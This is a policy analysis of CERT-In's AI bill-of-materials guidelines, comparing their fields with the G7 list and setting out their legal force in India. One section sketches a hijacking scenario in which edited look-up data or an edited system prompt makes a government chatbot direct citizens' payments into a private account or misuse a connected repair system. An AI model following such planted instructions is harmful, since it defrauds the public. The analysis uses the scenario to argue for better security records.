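In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its own minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies issued the list with the European Commission. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups, which cover the record itself, the system, the models, the data sets, infrastructure, security and performance. The G7 describes the elements as "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements, standards or legislation. India also isn't a G7 member, so the list is a source of ideas for an Indian department.

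The table compares it with both of CERT-In's lists.

| Information | AIBOM (19 fields) | SBOM (21 fields) | G7 list (50 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | No | Yes | Yes, for models and data sets |
| Author of the record | No | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamp of the record | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release date | No | Yes | Yes, for models |
| Patch status | No | Yes | No |
| End-of-support date | No | Yes | No |
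| Connections to outside services | No | No | Yes |
| Data the system looks up while running | No | No | Partly |
| Tools that an AI agent can call | No | No | Partly |
| System prompt | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Out-of-scope uses | Yes | No | Partly |
| Environmental impact | Yes | No | No |

The gaps in the first six rows are hard to explain, because CERT-In asks for all of this information earlier in the same document. The most serious gap is the missing hashes. On 27 March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) added SHA-256 hashes for every release that the company had checked and found clean. A department that had recorded hashes could have compared them with LiteLLM's in minutes, but the 19 fields don't include hashes.

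The department can partly remedy this by also asking for an SBOM, since the chatbot is software as well as AI. The SBOM would contain hashes for libraries such as LiteLLM. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that its AI elements are additions to the ordinary SBOM elements, but CERT-In's AI chapter never mentions the SBOM, so a buyer could easily assume that the AIBOM replaces it. It is also unclear whether 60 GB of trained parameters would count as a "software component" and so need a hash. The department should settle this in the contract by asking for a hash of every model file.

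The author and timestamp are less of a problem in practice. SPDX 3.0.1 requires every file to include its creator and creation time, so an integrator that uses SPDX will supply both anyway. Both are optional in CycloneDX.

Patch status and end-of-support dates suit AI models less well than ordinary software. The developer of an open-weight model may never patch it and may release a newer model instead. An entry of "no support promised" would still be useful, because the department would know from the start that the integrator was responsible for repairs.

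### Prompts, look-ups and tools

The other gaps would show once the chatbot became more capable. Suppose after a year it can look up the department's rules on water connections before it replies, and open a job in the repair system. It is now an AI agent, meaning it can take actions through other software. It also has a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

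An attacker could make the chatbot tell people to pay connection fees into a private account, either by editing the fees page in the rules or by editing the system prompt. Neither edit would change the model, its training data, its hashes or any of the 19 entries in the AIBOM. The AIBOM might also omit the link to the repair system, which a hijacked chatbot could use to do serious damage. An integrator could fit the link under "Software Dependencies" or "Output", but different integrators would choose different places, so a department searching the records of 30 chatbots would miss some of the links.

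The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group does better, but leaves gaps. Its "system data flow" element covers how data moves between components, the external services the system calls, the protocols agents use to communicate, and web look-ups. An integrator that filled it in properly would have to mention the repair system. The group has no element for the system prompt. It also discussed an element for how much a system can decide by itself, which would help people judge the damage from a compromise. It left this out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

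CERT-In's list better covers whether the chatbot does its job. The G7's performance elements cover resistance to attack and operational measures such as uptime and response time, so a chatbot could do well on all of them while sending half its complaints to the wrong office. The G7 list also omits energy use and includes a model's limitations in a general description, whereas CERT-In has a separate field for uses to avoid. A sensible department would start from CERT-In's 19 fields and add hashes, the author, the timestamp, data flow and the system prompt.

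### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Suppliers have two reasons to dislike disclosing this much in an AIBOM. A competitor who obtained it could learn which base model and data a company uses, and these may be most of what the company has to sell. An attacker could learn which versions the company runs and which weaknesses remain. For the chatbot, the "Vulnerabilities" field might include the wording of prompts that got past its instructions.

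After the October attack, LiteLLM (2026) similarly argued that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out an attack before users have had time to upgrade. The company is therefore setting up a private registry that will offer fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. If fixes can be that useful to an attacker, a list of unfixed flaws is surely more useful.

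The malware in the LiteLLM attacks reached whoever downloaded the library during those few hours, so keeping a component list secret would have protected none of them. Secrecy matters more against an attacker who has picked one target and wants to know how to get in. That is a realistic worry for a government department, and it justifies limiting who can read the list, but not going without one.

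CERT-In recommends encryption and access control for AIBOM data. It also advises keeping public and private versions of an SBOM. The AI chapter doesn't repeat that advice, but the department could easily do the same with its AIBOM. A public version for the chatbot could give its name, developer, licence, intended uses and uses to avoid, which citizens have some reason to know. The private version would include software versions, vulnerabilities and security controls.

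Having two versions of the AIBOM protects secrets from outsiders but not from the customer. An integrator that considers its training method a trade secret still has to decide how much to tell the department, and a confidentiality clause is probably the best protection it will get.

CERT-In's advice to include scripts, settings and model weights makes the problem worse, because an AIBOM containing them would be close to a copy of the product. Publishing the weights of Sarvam-30B would do no harm, since anyone can already download them, but publishing those of Complaints-30B could expose personal details the model may have memorised from the complaints. Configuration settings can be just as sensitive, as LiteLLM's published master key showed.

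An AIBOM could include a 64-digit hash of the model's weights instead of the weights themselves, which would serve most of the same purpose. An auditor with permission to see the model could use the hash to confirm that it was the right one, and someone who stole the AIBOM would not get the weights. The weights, scripts and settings could stay in a restricted store, with passwords and keys removed.

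## Which organisations the guidelines reach, and with what force

The integrator and the department will argue over trade secrets only if the integrator has to supply an AIBOM. CERT-In's guidelines alone do not require it to, so whether it has to depends on who the customer is, what the contract says and who audits the system afterwards.

In section 2.2, CERT-In says the guidelines are for software consumers, developers, and integrators or resellers. This covers almost any organisation with a computer. CERT-In adds that they are "especially" for government, the public sector, essential services, and the software export and services industries, which gives these groups priority without excluding others.

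CERT-In wrote that scope for SBOMs. The first recommendation in the AI chapter, 9.4.1.1, covers a slightly different group. It omits software exporters and service companies and adds organisations in "AI-driven development and services". The phrase probably means companies that build AI products or sell services based on them. It could also include companies that use AI coding tools to write ordinary software, such as accounting programs, as much of the industry now does. CERT-In gives healthcare, finance and government as examples of "essential services".

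The AI chapter asks more of some groups than of others:

| Recommendation | Verb | Government and public sector | Essential services | AI developers and service companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an AIBOM when buying AI | Should | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get an AIBOM with every AI product | Must | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep an AIBOM for every AI system | Must | Yes | Yes | No |
| Get all 19 fields | Must | Yes | No | No |
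| Get a VEX when someone finds a flaw | Should | Yes | No | No |

A private hospital should therefore receive an AIBOM with its diagnostic software, but CERT-In doesn't require the AIBOM to include all 19 fields. The third row is the most demanding, because it covers systems "being used" as well as new purchases. If that wording is read literally, a department would need an AIBOM for a model it bought in 2023 and for any public chatbot its clerks use to draft letters.

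### "Must" under the heading "Recommendations"

Every "must" in that table comes from a list headed "Recommendations", and the executive summary says that departments are "encouraged" to make SBOMs "a mandatory standard practice". This mix of optional and mandatory language makes sense as advice on procurement. A department may choose whether to follow the guidelines, but if it does, it should make them mandatory for its suppliers.

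The AI chapter sets no deadline for having an AIBOM and no penalty for lacking one. The quantum chapter mentions penalties, but as terms for contracts with service providers.

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act gives CERT-In two powers, according to its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025). Under sub-section (4), CERT-In issues guidelines and advisories. Under sub-section (6), it can demand information from and give directions to service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person". Ignoring such a demand or direction is an offence under sub-section (7).

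CERT-In used the stronger power on 28 April 2022, when it directed organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Its website still lists its Directions under section 70B separately from the guidelines on bills of materials. A company breaks the law if it waits a week to report an attack on its chatbot, but not merely by lacking an AIBOM for the chatbot.

CERT-In also has the power to demand information. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, it could order the integrator to say which versions it had installed and on which machines. The integrator would have to answer even if it had never written an AIBOM, though it could answer much faster with one.

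### The 2025 audit policy

CERT-In published the audit policy on 25 July 2025, 16 days after the guidelines. CERT-In expects organisations to have all their information systems audited at least once a year, and it keeps a list of approved ("empanelled") auditors. Business Standard called the policy the first such directive for the private sector. Mondaq's legal commentary *What do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 mean* also uses the language of obligation, referring to what CERT-In "mandates".

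CERT-In lists 26 types of audit, the last of which is an audit of SBOMs, QBOMs and AIBOMs. CERT-In says these audits "may be carried out", so an organisation can decline this one. But under section 8, auditors must include CERT-In's guidelines and directions in the scope of an audit "by default". An auditor who follows that rule will ask about AIBOMs during an ordinary annual audit, even if nobody ordered a separate audit of them.

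If the auditor finds that the department has no AIBOM for its chatbot, the auditor can record this as a departure from CERT-In's guidelines. The department must then act on the finding, or its head must personally authorise an exception. Signing an exception is awkward for the head, so this requirement may persuade more departments to comply than a small fine would.

CERT-In calls the policy "binding" on approved auditors and on the organisations they audit "under the relevant provisions". Its sanctions fall mainly on the auditors and range from a place on a watch list to suspension, removal from the approved list and legal action. CERT-In can remove an auditor for failing to cover the agreed scope, among other grounds. An auditor therefore has more to lose by not asking for an AIBOM than the department has by not having one. A company also seems to have a fairly strong argument that calling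 a guideline binding doesn't make it a direction, which matters because the offence in sub-section (7) concerns directions and demands for information.

An AIBOM audit also covers less than the AIBOM itself. CERT-In says the audit focuses on known vulnerabilities, licences and supply-chain risks. An auditor could check all of these for Complaints-30B without checking whether its accuracy scores were right.

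### Three more documents in 2026

On 25 May 2026, CERT-In published its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, a 38-page plan for defending against attackers who use AI. Its table of technical controls includes "adherence" to version 2.0 of the guidelines. The title given for the guidelines in the table mentions software, quantum technology and cryptography but omits AI and hardware, although the link leads to the full document. Later in the plan, CERT-In says organisations should adopt the AIBOM to see what their AI systems depend on.

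The Blueprint also has a timetable, which calls for organisations to inventory their AI systems between days 8 and 30. This inventory is simpler than an AIBOM because it lists only the systems, not their parts, but organisations can't write AIBOMs for systems they don't know about. CERT-In "encouraged" organisations to apply these measures according to their own risks. The law firm JSA (2026) likewise summarised the contents as recommendations.

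On 10 June, CERT-In issued a separate document for suppliers, *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026). It covers global and domestic technology providers operating in India, including software vendors, cloud companies and integrators. Under these guidelines, providers should give "Indian customers including CERT-In" bills of materials for hardware, software, cryptography, AI and quantum technology, and update them regularly.

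This goes further than the 2025 guidelines in two ways. Suppliers should now give AIBOMs to Indian customers outside government and essential services, such as private retailers, and CERT-In should receive copies. The wording could mean that CERT-In should get AIBOMs only for products it buys itself, but CERT-In uses similar wording about alerts on newly discovered flaws, which it clearly wants in every case. With a national collection of AIBOMs, CERT-In could find and warn the users of a compromised library within hours, but the collection would also be an attractive target for spies. CERT-In gives suppliers an email address for security reports, but no format or portal for bills of materials.

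The June document mostly uses "should" and "may" under its strict-sounding headings, "Specific Obligations" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement". Customers and CERT-In may test a supplier's products, ask for documents and hire outside auditors, but there is no penalty for a supplier that refuses. The same document says that incidents "are required to be reported" within six hours, citing the 2022 Directions, so CERT-In's choice of verbs is evidently deliberate.

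The most recent addition is a set of guidelines for AI security audits, issued on 4 November. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations must classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. Audits should cover nine areas, including data quality, bias and model management. Organisations must also keep logs for 180 days and be able to trace training data, configurations, prompts and system changes throughout a system's life. Even a complete AIBOM would supply only part of that evidence, because it has no field for prompts.

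The legal force of the November guidelines is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In names no legal provision, no starting date and no consequences for organisations that don't follow them. By contrast, the 2022 Directions already require organisations to follow the six-hour rule.

### Six organisations

| Organisation | What CERT-In asks it to do about AIBOMs | Main document |
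|---|---|---|
| Government department | Get one with all 19 fields; keep one for every AI system | 2025 guidelines |
| Bank | Get one with every AI product; keep one for every AI system | 2025 guidelines |
| Stockbroker | The same, if finance always counts as an essential service | 2025 guidelines |
| Software exporter | Ask its own suppliers for them, if its work is "AI-driven" | 2025 guidelines |
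| Private AI start-up | Ask its suppliers for them; give them to Indian customers | 2025 guidelines, June 2026 guidelines |
| Foreign model provider | Give them to Indian customers and CERT-In | June 2026 guidelines |

CERT-In would not penalise any of these six simply for ignoring the request. The pressure on them comes from other sources and varies a good deal.

Whether a government department gets an AIBOM depends almost entirely on the tender, so its best chance to use the guidelines is before it signs the contract. If the tender asks for an AIBOM, the integrator has to supply one to win the work, and the contract can make the last payment conditional on it. If the tender doesn't mention one, the integrator can treat the AIBOM as an extra and charge for it. The department could point to CERT-In's recommendation, but the integrator never agreed to follow it.

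**Banks** also answer to the Reserve Bank of India, whose 2024 advisory covers SBOMs. An advisory has less force than a rule, but few banks would want to ignore one from their regulator. For AIBOMs, banks have only CERT-In's guidelines, which treat public-sector and private banks differently. If the State Bank of India and a private bank bought the same fraud-detection model, CERT-In would want all 19 fields for the State Bank because it is in the public sector. The private bank would also need an AIBOM, but not necessarily with all 19 fields.

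The Securities and Exchange Board of India regulates stockbrokers. Its Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework of August 2024 is binding and requires software bills of materials (SBOMs) for critical systems. If a broker added an AI assistant to its trading platform, the SBOM wouldn't have to list the uses to avoid, even though bad advice from the assistant could cost customers money.

The Reserve Bank and the securities regulator both acted in 2024, at least six months before CERT-In set out the AIBOM, so neither could have referred to its 19 fields. Both regulators could still adopt the fields later. Incident reporting provides a precedent. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes banks' duties to the Reserve Bank as aligned with the national timelines, and insurers must report incidents both to their own regulator and to CERT-In. If a financial regulator wrote the AIBOM into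 its rules, banks or brokers would have to get one.

CERT-In includes **software exporters** in the scope of the guidelines, but the duties to supply an AIBOM concern buyers in India. The guidelines therefore don't require an exporter in Pune that sells a medical AI product to a German hospital to give the hospital an AIBOM. The hospital might still ask for one, and foreign law may matter more to the exporter than the guidelines do. CERT-In mentions the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as an example of regulation that promotes SBOMs.

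Whether a **private start-up** needs an AIBOM depends on its customers. If it sells a job-application sorting tool to small shops, probably none of them will ask for one, but a ministry or large bank may require one before buying the same tool. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In's November audit guidelines allow no exemption for start-ups with high-risk or critical systems. Writing an AIBOM takes much the same work at a company of five people as at one of 5,000, so the burden is heavier for the smaller company. A start-up that rents its model from another company also can't fill in many of the fields until that company answers its questions.

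That other company may well be a foreign model provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all of which sell access to models whose parameters and training data they keep secret. CERT-In's June guidelines cover global providers "operating in India", which surely includes a company with an Indian office and paying Indian customers. It is less clear whether they cover a foreign laboratory that puts an open-weight model on Hugging Face and has no dealings with the Indians who download it.

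A provider that the guidelines clearly cover could still send an AIBOM that lists data sets, hardware and energy use as "not disclosed". Even Sarvam AI doesn't name its data sets. A single department has little power to insist on fuller answers, because the provider would hardly notice losing its business. A common clause in all central government contracts would be harder to refuse.

### Voluntary guidance, or a standard that is hard to refuse?

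The AIBOM is arguably voluntary. CERT-In puts its "musts" under "Recommendations", and it has not used its stronger legal power for bills of materials, though that power has been available throughout. It also seems to care more about SBOMs. In the June guidelines, CERT-In asks for SBOMs by name in three places but mentions AI only in one list of five kinds of bill of materials.

The opposite view is that the guidelines' legal status matters less than the consequences of not following them, which can arise without CERT-In prosecuting anyone. A supplier can lose a tender, and a department can receive an adverse audit finding that its head must deal with. After a serious breach, an organisation may have to explain to a court, a regulator or an insurer why it ignored published advice from the national cybersecurity agency.

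Both views are right about different organisations. An AIBOM is likely to become a normal requirement for companies that sell AI to government, provided that departments put it in their tenders. It remains voluntary in practice for start-ups with only private customers. Banks and brokers are in between, because their regulators already want SBOMs and could extend the demand to AI.

There is little evidence yet of how widely AIBOMs have been adopted. Neither the Blueprint nor the June guidelines give figures for how many organisations keep one or how many suppliers provide one. The most useful test would be to count the government tenders in which buyers ask for an AIBOM. This would be fairly easy, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The cost of preparing an AIBOM is just as uncertain. CERT-In's statement that the advantages of an SBOM "should outweigh the costs" of learning and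 managing it is an aim rather than a finding.
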